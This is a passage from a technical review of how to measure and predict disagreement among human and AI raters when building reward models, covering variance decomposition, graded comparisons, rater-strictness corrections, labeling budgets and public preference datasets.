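The variance of those 1,000 ratings has four possible sources. The responses may differ in ways the model can't detect. Some raters are stricter than others and score everything lower. Raters may also have lasting disagreements about a particular response, apart from differences in strictness. Finally, a rater's score for the same response may vary from moment to moment.

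Suppose these sources contribute variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, for a total of 1.5. Anonymous single ratings show only the total, but pairs of ratings can separate the parts. Half the average squared difference between two ratings equals the variance from the sources that differ between them, because anything they share cancels out.

| Two ratings from | Half the average squared difference | Sources included |
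|---|---|---|
| Different raters, different responses | 1.5 | All four |
| Different raters, same response | 1.1 | Strictness, disagreement, noise |
| One rater, different responses | 1.2 | Response differences, disagreement, noise |
| One rater, same response twice | 0.3 | Noise |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives 0.4 for differences between responses, and subtracting the third from the first gives 0.3 for strictness. The last row gives the noise directly, which leaves 0.5 for lasting disagreement. The third row requires a record of who gave each rating, and the fourth requires repeat labels.

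The calculation can count a rater's taste as strictness. A rater who dislikes jokes will score a whole group of jokes low, just as a strict rater would. The researcher can tell taste from strictness only by looking at the same rater's scores for other kinds of response.

Educational researchers call this approach generalizability theory. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) illustrates it with simulated scores for 120 requests written by learners of English. Three simulated human raters score each request once. Differences between requests account for 62% of the variance, and differences in how strict the raters are account for 10%. The other 28% mixes the raters' lasting disagreements about particular requests with noise, because no human rater scores a request twice.

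The simulated AI raters score each request five times, which separates a rater's inconsistency with itself from its disagreement with other raters. A single AI model with a single prompt agrees with itself at about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the reliability of its scores is only 0.74 when other models and prompts count as equally valid raters.

Some of the noise comes from rating forms that make raters pick one rating even when they find several acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates this forced choice from rater error. Someone torn between a 3 and a 4 may choose differently the second time without having changed their mind.

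### Graded comparisons

Graded comparisons fall between plain comparisons and ratings because raters also say how much better one response is. Plain comparisons determine only the ratio of the score gap to the total spread, but graded comparisons can determine the gap and the spread separately if each grade stands for a known range of score differences.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) fix these ranges in a reward model that outputs a mean and a variance. A score difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger a significant one. If the differences follow a bell curve, the share of raters above a cut-off is Φ((gap − cut-off) / spread).

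Suppose 69% of raters call A at least slightly better, and 31% call it much better:

1. Φ(0.5) is 69% and Φ(−0.5) is 31%, so (gap − 0.5) / spread = 0.5 and (gap − 1.5) / spread = −0.5.
2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 1 / spread = 1, so the spread is 1.
3. The first equation then gives a gap of 1.

If the shares are 60% and 40%, the right-hand sides become 0.25 and −0.25. The gap is still 1, but the spread is 2. The full set of labels looks like this:

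| | B much better | B slightly better | About the same | A slightly better | A much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 1, spread 1 | 1% | 6% | 24% | 38% | 31% |
| Gap 1, spread 2 | 11% | 12% | 17% | 20% | 40% |

The method works even when the gap is zero. A plain vote would then split 50–50 whatever the spread, but 38% of raters would declare a tie if the spread were 1 and 20% if it were 2.

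Graded ratings still give the total spread for a pair, not the spread for each response. If the scores are independent, grades on all three pairs among three responses are enough to find each response's variance, whereas plain votes require at least four responses. In the earlier example with a joke, the squared total spread is 2 between the two plain replies and 10 between the joke and either of them, which gives variances of 1, 1 and 9. But correlated scores with a variance of 5 for every reply would produce the same totals, so grades can't distinguish the two cases. During training, Zhang, Wang and colleagues set the correlation to the share of raters who declared a tie, multiplied by a tuned factor. This is a rough guide, since ties are also common when the responses are close and opinions vary little.

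School test results pose the same problem when they are published only as the number of students at levels such as "Basic", "Proficient" and "Advanced". Reardon, Shear and colleagues (2016), in *Using Heteroskedastic Ordered Probit Models to Recover Moments of Continuous Test Score*, show that these counts determine each school's mean and standard deviation, apart from a zero point and unit shared by all schools. They assume that a single rescaling of the test would turn every school's scores into a bell curve. Their estimates are unbiased except when groups are small. Four ratings of a pair of responses are a very small group, so a reward model has to combine evidence from similar pairs.

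### When raters place the cut-offs differently

A test has the same cut-offs for every student, but each rater decides what "much better" means. Suppose all raters see the same gap of 1, so the true spread is zero. If 31% call it "much better", 38% call it "slightly better" and 31% call it "about the same", the shares above the two cut-offs are again 69% and 31%. The calculation would give a spread of 1, even though the raters differ only in how they use the labels.

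*A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (Padgett, 2026) finds the same ambiguity in a survey with a single question about happiness. People in Indonesia tend to give higher answers than people elsewhere. They may be happier, or may just answer such questions more positively. Several labels from each rater on different pairs would help, because a habit of saying "much better" would show up across them.

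A habit that all raters share is less serious. If everyone's cut-offs are really 1 and 3, all gaps and spreads come out at half their true size, but their proportions are correct. If the cut-offs are really 0.5 and 2.5, a pair with a gap of 1 and a spread of 1 appears to have a gap of 0.75 and a spread of 0.5, so the proportions are wrong too.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Preferences*, 2026) learn the cut-offs together with the scores instead of fixing them by hand. They tested this by shifting training labels by one level. Even with every label shifted, the model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed close to the 84% it reached with clean labels. However, the model has one set of cut-offs for all raters and outputs a single score per response, so it uses the grades to improve the scores rather than to estimate spread.

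### How rating scales distort the spread

Ratings also depend on how people use the scale. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored the same teams' proposals, and each rater's average score fell between 3.05 and 5.36. Their agreement was close to zero on a statistic that counts differences in strictness as disagreement. But their scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so they partly agreed about which teams did better.

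The steps on a scale may also be unequal. Calculating a variance treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. But on the seven-point accuracy scale that OpenAI's raters used for summaries, any unsupported statement, however small, limits the score to 5, two points below a perfect summary. A completely false summary scores 1, only three points below the 4 given to one with a substantial error. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that raters are often unsure how to express quality as a number at all.

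Some steps on a rating scale may not even be in order. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) examined how nine AI models rated social media posts for signs of hate speech. The estimated cut-offs between answers were out of order for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. The models still agreed closely on the question about violence, so high agreement doesn't prove that a scale works properly.

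The ends of the scale also limit the variance. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings with mean m have a variance of at most (m − 1)(5 − m), which occurs when every rating is a 1 or a 5.

| Mean rating | Largest possible variance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 1.75 |
| 4.9 | 0.39 |

A yes-or-no label is a scale with nothing but ends, so its variance always equals this maximum.

The effect is large even when opinions follow a bell curve. Suppose raters' opinions of two responses are centered on 3 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. If raters round to the nearest allowed number, the ratings have variances of 1.02 and 0.40. The better response appears less divisive only because the scale stops at 5. A model with shared cut-offs, like the one for graded comparisons, can correct this if its assumptions hold. Kishore recommends checking results against such a model when many scores are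 at the ends of the scale.

### Correcting for strict raters

The simplest correction is to subtract each rater's average score. This works if every rater scores the same responses, or a random sample of them. If one rater happens to get worse responses, subtracting the average removes some of the real difference in quality.

The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, estimates quality and strictness together. For a single question, the version that Sachdeva and Boudol describe reduces to

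log odds of rating k rather than k − 1 = quality − strictness − cut-off for k.

If one rater is equally likely to give a response a 3 or a 4, a rater one unit stricter will choose the 4 only 27% of the time when deciding between the two. The model can estimate strictness when raters score different sets of responses, but the sets must overlap. If two groups of raters have no responses in common and no other raters' scores link them, lower scores from one group could mean that its raters are stricter or that its responses are worse.

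In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied a version with separate cut-offs for each rater, which also detects people who avoid the ends of the scale. They used 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to news summaries in OpenAI's research on human feedback. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems. After the correction, two systems trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. The new ranking is tentative because the researchers fitted the model separately for each system. A joint version failed because the data could not determine its parameters.

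These corrections usually assume that a rater's strictness stays the same across responses and over time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that strictness may change over time or depend on what the rater has just seen. A rater may also be strict only about certain responses, which is more like a lasting disagreement than a scoring habit.

Developers should remove strictness to find divisive responses, but they need to keep it to predict the ratings users will give.

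### Are ratings or comparisons more reliable?

Comparisons have an advantage over ratings because a rater who is equally strict about both responses can still order them correctly. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts' rankings correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 when they made comparisons and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. That study concerned aesthetic judgments, not chatbot responses.

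Human data on chatbot responses suggest the opposite. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Zhang, Wang and colleagues report 0.27 for MultiPref, where raters gave graded comparisons, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where raters scored each response and the researchers converted the score differences into preferences. The comparison is rough because the two datasets have different prompts, responses and raters, any of which could explain the gap.

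Recent tests of AI raters don't favor comparisons either. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) converted AI models' ratings into comparisons and found no significant difference between the ratings and the comparisons in agreement with human labels. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that AI raters were more easily swayed by assertive, wordy or flattering responses when making comparisons, though people may not share these weaknesses.

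A decisive test would have the same people both rate and compare the same chatbot responses, and none of these studies did that. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) noted a lack of systematic comparisons between rating and comparison in text generation. Higher agreement would not show that a method measures spread better, because comparisons should produce more agreement simply by removing differences in how strictly people rate.

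### Predicting disagreement from the text

If ratings contain information about spread, a model should be able to learn which texts will divide people. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) tested this on three datasets of offensive, hateful or toxic text.

| Dataset | Texts | Typical raters per text | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 35,800 | 4 | 0 to 2 |
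| Hate speech | 5,990 | 11 | 0 to 2 |
| Toxicity | 106,000 | 5 | 0 to 4 |

An existing language model converted each text into a list of numbers, and a small network learned to make predictions from them. One version predicted the variance directly. Others predicted the proportion of raters who would give each score, and the researchers calculated the variance from that distribution. They tried four training objectives for these:

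- **Earth mover's distance** penalizes a prediction more when it puts raters further from their actual scores.
- **Earth mover's distance plus mean** adds a penalty for getting the average score wrong.
- **Cumulative cross-entropy** turns the scale into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a rating is above 0 or above 1.
- **Kullback–Leibler divergence** ignores the order of the scores, so mistaking a 4 for a 3 is as bad as mistaking it for a 0.

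As a baseline, they trained a model on labels that recorded only whether each rating was in the upper part of the scale. The table shows the average squared error in the predicted variance, and then the rank correlation between predicted and observed variance.

| Training objective | Offensive language | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no baseline | 0.218 / 0.344 | 0.275 / 0.435 | 2.203 / 0.290 |
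| Variance directly | 0.195 / 0.389 | 0.197 / 0.424 | 1.005 / 0.308 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.227 / 0.393 | 0.216 / 0.454 | 1.179 / 0.307 |
| Earth mover's distance plus mean | 0.206 / 0.386 | 0.197 / 0.445 | 1.087 / 0.303 |
| Cumulative cross-entropy | 0.248 / 0.371 | 0.204 / 0.449 | 1.056 / 0.306 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.251 / 0.372 | 0.206 / 0.445 | 1.061 / 0.298 |

Predicting the variance directly gave the lowest error, or tied for it, on every dataset. Predicting the full distribution ranked the texts slightly better on hate speech and about equally well on the other two.

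Predicting the distribution of ratings and predicting their variance directly don't estimate quite the same thing. Suppose a model can't distinguish texts that every rater scores 0 from texts that every rater scores 2. If it predicts the distribution, it counts the difference between the texts as spread, but if it predicts the variance directly, it correctly gives 0. This may partly explain why the distribution models rarely predicted variances near zero, even for texts on which raters agreed. Training on each text's variance requires at least two ratings per text, while a distribution model can learn from one.

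The yes-or-no baseline ranked the texts by variance almost as well as the other models, and on hate speech it did better than direct prediction. Much of the predictable difference in variance may therefore come from the mean. If raters all find a text harmless, they will choose the bottom of the scale, and even yes-or-no labels are enough to predict that. All five graded models estimated the size of the variance more accurately than the baseline on hate speech and toxicity, with the largest improvement on the five-point toxicity scale. On offensive language, three of them had larger errors than the baseline.

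The researchers also tested whether the models could detect that raters disagreed at all, using the F1 score, which combines the proportion of detections that are correct with the proportion of actual disagreements found. The models scored about 0.92 on toxicity. But raters disagreed on around 85% of those texts, so a model that always predicted disagreement would also score about 0.92.

Strongly divided texts were the hardest to predict. Zhang and Çöltekin measure division with an opposition index:

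index = 2 × (smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − middle share).

The index is 1 if half the raters are at each end of the scale, and 0 if one end is empty. For texts with an observed index near 1, the models predicted only about 0.4. The researchers suggest that such texts were rare in the training data, and that some divisions depend on raters' beliefs rather than the text.

Small samples could produce the same pattern. If 80% of people would give a text the lowest score and 20% the highest, its true index is 0.4. Four randomly chosen raters will split evenly about 15% of the time, giving an observed index of 1. A model that correctly predicted 0.4 would then appear to underestimate the division.

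## Is it better to label more items or to use more raters?

With a fixed number of labels, a developer can cover many items with one rater each or fewer items with several raters each. Doubling the raters per item halves the number of items. The best split depends on whether the labels are for training a model, testing one or measuring the spread of human judgment.

### Three ways to spend 50,000 labels

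An item labeled by K raters gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs of raters to compare, so ten raters give 45 pairs per item.

The table below shows three designs applied to the earlier group, in which half the items split raters 90–10 and half split them 50–50, for an average vote share of 70%. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Design | Rater pairs on the same item | Error in average vote share | Error in rate of disagreement |
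|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 items, 1 label each | 0 | 0.20 | No estimate possible |
| 25,000 items, 2 labels each | 25,000 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 items, 10 labels each | 225,000 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Collecting a second label per item makes disagreement measurable and takes almost nothing away from the precision of the average. For the same total number of labels, ten per item give nine times as many rater pairs as two, but the estimate of disagreement barely improves, because the 45 pairs on an item all come from the same ten labels. Ten labels do reveal more about the shape of the distribution of vote shares. They also give a rough vote share for each item, with a standard error of 10 to 16 points in this group.

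The average becomes less precise because labels on the same item partly repeat each other. Let V be the variance of the vote share from item to item, which is 0.04 here, and let W be the average of p(1 − p) within items, which is 0.17. The variance of the estimated average is (V + W/K)/N. For a fixed budget, this is larger than the single-label variance by a factor of

1 + (K − 1) × V/(V + W).

With ten labels per item the factor is 2.7, so the 50,000 labels are worth about 18,000 single labels on different items. If every item divided raters 70–30, V would be zero and nothing would be lost. If raters were unanimous on every item, the nine labels after the first would add nothing, and the 50,000 would be worth 5,000.

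A reward model learns vote shares by pooling similar items, so this calculation favors single labels for training. But it treats new items as free, which is roughly true when a language model writes the responses but not when an expert has to write each prompt. If a new item costs c times as much as a label, the best number of labels per item for estimating the average is √(c × W/V). In this example, that is about two labels if c is 1 and about four if c is 4.

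None of the three designs can measure lasting disagreement, which requires repeat labels.

### The experiment in *Judging with Confidence*

*Judging with Confidence* compared 50,000 prompts with one label each to 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. The researchers trained two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to read a prompt with two responses and write the probability that raters would prefer the second.

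The training methods also differed. With ten labels, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce the observed vote share as text. With one label, they used reinforcement learning. The model wrote a probability p and received the Brier reward, a proper scoring rule equal to 1 − (p − y)², where y was 1 if the rater preferred the second response and 0 otherwise. A second version used a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

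The test set had 1,000 other prompts with ten labels each. The table shows the average squared difference between the predicted and observed vote shares.

| Method | Training labels | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 × 10 | 0.097 | 0.114 |
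| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 5,000 × 10 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Temperature scaling | – | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Best result from prompting alone | – | 0.107 | 0.157 |

With the Brier reward, the models trained on single labels had the lowest error. Gemma's typical error was still about 28 percentage points, compared with 31 for fine-tuning, though part of this is noise in the test labels. The researchers attribute the advantage of single labels to having ten times as many different prompts.

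The training method matters at least as much here as the design of the dataset. Training with the log reward used the same 50,000 labels, but on Qwen it did worse than either kind of fine-tuning. Switching from the Brier reward to the log reward raised Qwen's error by 0.030, more than the 0.025 gap between the Brier version and plain fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning may also have been a poor way to use the ten labels. It rewards the model only for producing the exact target text, so if the observed share is 0.7, an answer of 0.6 is as wrong as 0.1. The Brier reward gives more credit to closer answers. Temperature scaling, which adjusts an untrained model's confidence with a single number fitted to held-out data, beat both kinds of fine-tuning on Gemma.

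In one further run, the researchers kept the method the same and trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. It did worse than the version trained on 50,000 prompts with one label each. This is the best evidence in the paper for using more items, but it involves only one model. The main reinforcement learning runs also made a single pass through the data. If this run did too, it had a tenth as many prompts to train on, and extra passes might have narrowed the gap. The researchers also didn't test a design in between, such as 25,000 prompts with two labels each.

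The models predict only the vote share, which is the only kind of spread a model can learn from single labels. The experiment therefore can't show which design is better for separating disagreement among raters from the model's own uncertainty. The researchers say that separating the two would require a distribution over the predicted probability, which they chose not to train.

The labels came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google language model, rather than from people. For each label, the researchers asked the model to choose a response while playing one of seven personas. Six were specialists, such as a safety advocate or a champion of concise writing. The seventh was an everyday user, drawn four times as often as each specialist.

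They did test the trained models on human labels from PandaLM, where three experts judged each of about 1,000 items. With the Brier reward, Gemma matched the majority on 73.2% of items, against 68.6% for fine-tuning and 72.5% for fine-tuning with written reasoning. The ranking was the same for Qwen, at 73.0%, 70.3% and 71.9%. The Brier reward therefore beat fine-tuning with written reasoning by only about one percentage point, and the test measured agreement with the majority, not whether the models predicted how much people disagree.

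### Do language models disagree the way people do?

Cost is a strong reason to simulate raters. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates about $1.30 to $1.55 per sample for human preference data and $0.01 to $0.02 for synthetic data. At those prices, 50,000 samples would cost at least $65,000 from people and at most $1,000 from language models.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can predict how human raters will split. It used models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and five sets of human labels, covering hate speech, three kinds of emotion and the helpfulness of chatbot responses.

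Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, and developers train them largely on problems with checkable answers. Ni and colleagues compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with chat models built on the same base models but trained on human feedback. On items where at least a third of raters were in the minority, the reasoning models predicted the split more accurately in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items they did so in 62%, so they were weaker only on divided items.

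Asking the ordinary chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions on divided items in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself was not the problem. The researchers read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and a chat model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the chat model's response took people's different backgrounds into account, while the reasoning model's response focused on the labeling guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage this assumption. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may behave differently.

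The results for chatbot responses, from the dataset HelpSteer2, are the most relevant to reward models. The first column below is the correlation between predicted and observed variance on random items, and the other columns are the average error in the predicted vote share. The figures for language models are averages over model sizes, with no examples in the prompt.

| Predictor | Correlation of variance, random items | Error, random items | Error, divided items |
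|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Chat models, step-by-step reasoning | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning models | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ModernBERT, trained on human labels | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| DeBERTa-V3, trained on human labels | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The best language model reached a correlation of only 0.23, so none could reliably predict which responses would divide people. The two small models trained on human labels look much better on divided items, but their correlations of about zero suggest that they may be doing little more than answering 50% every time. That answer would give an error of at most 0.17, because the vote share on these items always lies between one third and two thirds. On average, the language models did worse than this constant answer would.

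Human labels were more clearly useful for hate speech and negative emotions. DeBERTa-V3 reached correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 on these tasks, while the best language models reached 0.46 and 0.44.

How researchers ask a model for a prediction also affects its accuracy. Ni and colleagues compared asking a model directly what share of raters would give a label with asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. The direct question gave better predictions for divided items in 98% of comparisons. *Judging with Confidence* produced its labels by counting individual answers, although its personas may have given more realistic variation than repeating the same question would.

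Personas don't fully solve the problem. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate raters with particular demographic traits on subjective tasks such as judging toxicity and politeness. The simulated labels agreed only moderately with human ones, and the best way to combine the two depended on the dataset.

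For a budget experiment to be informative, simulated raters need to disagree with each other about as much as people do, but they don't need to copy people exactly. If they disagree less than people, their labels on the same item repeat each other more, and the experiment exaggerates the benefit of labeling more items. The experiment understates that benefit if they disagree more.

### What other budget studies found

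Earlier work on training data mostly favors labeling more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2014 paper in which Lin, Mausam and Weld argue that single labels on more items are worth more than several labels per item. It also cites a 2008 study of when to buy extra labels, in which Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis assume that each item has one correct answer, so that extra labels only remove errors.

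Extra labels per item have diminishing returns even when the goal is to predict how people vary. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) measured how much other raters' votes help to predict a held-out rater's vote on the same item. In three datasets of emotions in dialogue, the second vote reduced log loss only 32% to 38% as much as the first did.

Testing a model differs from training one because a single vote is not enough to check a predicted vote share precisely. Homan and colleagues simulated tests that compare two models against human ratings, using distributions fitted to real datasets. When they scored models by the average error in the predicted mean rating, adding raters per item helped more than adding items, up to about 100 raters per item. Even with 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total. When they instead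 counted the items on which each model came closer to the raters, adding items helped more. Small errors in the human average rarely change which model is closer, so reducing those errors with more raters helps little.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) ran similar simulations for categorical labels in *Forest vs Tree*. They looked for the smallest budget at which a test could distinguish a model that matched the human distribution from a slightly distorted version. The table shows the best design at that budget, with the number of items rounded.

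| Dataset | Scoring the majority label | Scoring the full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 items × 1 rater | 8 items × 120 raters |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 items × 1 rater | 6 items × 80 raters |
| Offensive language | 1,250 items × 2 raters | 7 items × 140 raters |

For one dataset of tweets about jobs, the best design for scoring the full distribution used 240 raters per item with a budget of 250 labels, so it covered only one item.

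Eight items are too few to test a reward model. Tests that small work in the simulation because the distorted model is about equally wrong on every item. A real reward model might predict disagreement well for recipes and badly for politics, and a handful of items would not reveal that. The simulated models also gave a set of individual answers for each item instead of a probability, which adds noise when there are few answers. Pandita and colleagues list this among their limitations, and did not check the results with newly collected data. When they looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the clearest test result, the best number of raters for scoring the full distribution fell to between one and eight on the real datasets.

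*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) makes a more moderate recommendation. It suggests labeling more items to score the majority opinion, and often using more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion.

All these estimates assume that labels on different items are independent, but one strict rater can affect every item they label. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis while keeping track of raters. On toxic comments, where the same raters labeled batches of 20, the budget needed rose from 500 to 2,500 for comparing majority labels and from 500 to 1,000 for comparing distributions by average error. Measuring this effect requires a dataset with rater identifiers.

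### Mixing single labels with a smaller multi-rater sample

A mixed design gives most items one label and a random sample of items several. *Judging with Confidence* in effect used this design, since it trained its best models on 50,000 single labels and tested them on 1,000 items with ten labels each. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposed a similar design for the training data itself, dividing a fixed number of labels unevenly so that some examples have one label and others have several.

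A budget of 50,000 labels could also include repeats:

| Part of the dataset | Items | Labels per item | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 34,000 | 1 | 34,000 |
| Several raters | 1,000 | 10, from different raters | 10,000 |
| Repeats | 2,000 | 3, two from one rater and one from another | 6,000 |

This design covers 37,000 items, 74% as many as single labels alone would cover. The developer trains the model to predict vote shares from the single labels and keeps the ten-rater sample out of training to check how accurate those predictions are. If the items resemble the group at the start of this section, the ten-rater sample also measures the average rate of disagreement with a standard error of about 0.6 points. If raters contradict themselves 12% of the time, as in the earlier example, the repeats would measure average lasting disagreement with a standard error of about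 0.03 on its scale from 0 to 1.

The 10,000 labels for the second part could instead go to 5,000 items with two raters each. The estimate of average disagreement would be almost as precise, and the sample would cover five times as many items, which makes it easier to compare topics or kinds of response. Ten labels per item are better for checking predictions about individual items.

The items with extra labels should be a random sample. If a developer adds raters only to items that look controversial, the measured disagreement will be too high for the whole dataset. Targeting can still be useful for other purposes. Wen and colleagues found that rules for choosing which items get extra votes worked better than spreading votes evenly on two of their three datasets. To target controversial items and still estimate disagreement across the whole dataset, a developer can give those items a higher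 chance of selection and then weight each selected item by the inverse of its chance.

The mixed design is the better choice when new items are plentiful and the developer needs both a model that works on a wide range of prompts and evidence that its predicted spread is right. It is less useful when items are scarce. For example, a hospital with only 500 real patient questions can't get more, so once each question has one label, it can spend the rest of its budget only on more raters or on repeat labels from the same raters.

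## Which public datasets support an estimate of spread?

Several public datasets can support an estimate of the vote share, and a few can support an estimate of the score distribution. Lasting disagreement is harder to measure, because none of the datasets described here has a planned set of repeat labels. Eight questions help to judge what a dataset can show:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
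| How many raters labeled each item? | Disagreement is visible only with at least two |
| Did the developers release every label? | An average or a majority verdict hides the spread |
| Do the labels have rater identifiers? | Identifiers reveal strict raters and differences between groups |
| Did any rater label the same item twice? | Repeats separate lasting disagreement from momentary noise |
| Could raters declare a tie or abstain? | Without that option, indifferent raters have to guess |
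| Are the labels comparisons or ratings? | Comparisons give vote shares, and ratings give score distributions |
| Who were the raters? | Other people may be divided differently |
| Did the developers remove disputed labels or items? | Removal makes people look more united than they are |

### Datasets with one rater per item

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. Raters chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let raters interpret these terms for themselves, so some of the variation in the labels may come from different definitions.

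HH-RLHF has one label per pair because each rater judged their own conversation. Wang, He and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% for this dataset, but nobody could calculate that rate from single labels. The rate also isn't enough to work out how people divide on each pair, because two raters would agree about 63% of the time if every pair split people 75–25, or if people were unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and evenly split on the rest.

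Chatbot Arena has the same limitation. Visitors to this website put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer or a tie. One release has 33,000 conversations from 13,000 IP addresses, collected between April and June 2023, according to *LLM-Feedback*, an online collection of feedback datasets. Researchers can use the release's anonymized user identifiers to link one person's votes on different questions, but there are only about 2.5 conversations per address, and people rarely ask the same question.

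PRISM has much more information about its raters. It links 1,500 participants from 75 countries to their ratings in 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. But participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely rated the same response. The exact repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM were accidental.

A newer dataset includes models from 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It records each rater's age, ethnicity, political affiliation and country, along with separate judgments of qualities such as communication style and trustworthiness. Raters can declare a tie. The dataset is useful for comparing groups, but each conversation appears to have only one rater, so estimating the spread on a particular pair still requires pooling similar pairs.

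### Datasets with several raters per item

MultiPref is one of the more useful datasets for estimating vote shares. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives its size as 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Four people labeled each pair, two of them ordinary raters and two of them experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field. They said which response was better overall and whether the difference was clear or slight, and judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. Ties made up 26% of labels after the researchers removed overly long texts.

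The two kinds of rater make it possible to put a minimum on lasting disagreement without repeat labels. Suppose 90% of experts and 50% of ordinary raters choose A. The rates of disagreement are then:

- 18% between two experts
- 50% between two ordinary raters
- 50% between an expert and an ordinary rater

Two raters from the same group therefore disagree 34% of the time on average, compared with 42% for two raters drawn at random from a pool with equal numbers of each group. On average, one rater contradicts themselves no more often than two raters from the same group disagree, so the earlier formula for repeat labels gives a lasting disagreement of at least 2 × (0.42 − 0.34) = 0.16. The true total may be much larger, since experts also differ among themselves. The same calculation works for age, country or any other trait that a dataset records.

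Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more labels per item for Infinity-Chat, the dataset in *Artificial Hivemind*. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of responses, for a total of 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. If opinions follow a bell curve, the standard deviation calculated from 25 ratings has a typical error of about 14%, compared with 46% for three ratings.

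Fifty prompts are too few to represent everything people ask a chatbot, and these were all short English requests with many acceptable answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". The researchers chose them to study that kind of request, so the rate of disagreement is weak evidence about coding or factual questions. The responses may also be very similar, since the same paper found that different models often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts. People could split evenly between two similar responses without caring which one they get.

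The disagreement score that Jiang and colleagues use for comparisons doesn't separate raters who are split from raters who agree that the two responses are tied. It is the share of votes that did not go to the more popular response, with each tie counted as half a vote for that response. If 13 raters prefer one response and 12 prefer the other, the score is 0.48. If all 25 declare a tie, the score is 0.50. A researcher looking for divisive pairs should therefore count the ties separately.

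DICES, a dataset from Google, has even more raters per item, but they judged whether a chatbot conversation was safe instead of which response was better. They could answer yes, no or unsure. One part has 990 conversations, each labeled by 60 to 70 raters from the United States and India. In the other, 123 American raters each labeled all 350 conversations. Because those 123 raters saw the same items, comparing their labels is a good way to look for lasting differences between them, though only about safety.

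Community Alignment, from Meta, has about 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries, who chose the best of four responses. Most prompts have one rater, but more than 2,500 have at least ten, which resembles the mixed design in the previous section. Choices among four responses also give some information about how one person's opinions of different responses are correlated, which two-way comparisons do not show.

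The test set of PandaLM, a model for judging other models' responses, has labels from three experts on each of about 1,000 pairs. Three labels per pair are enough to show disagreement, but if no expert declares a tie, the observed vote share for a response can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

OpenAssistant, a large project in which volunteers wrote and rated conversations, collected several ratings for many messages. The main public files give the average rating and the number of raters but not the individual ratings, so they don't show how much the raters disagreed.

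### How HelpSteer2 lost most of its disagreement

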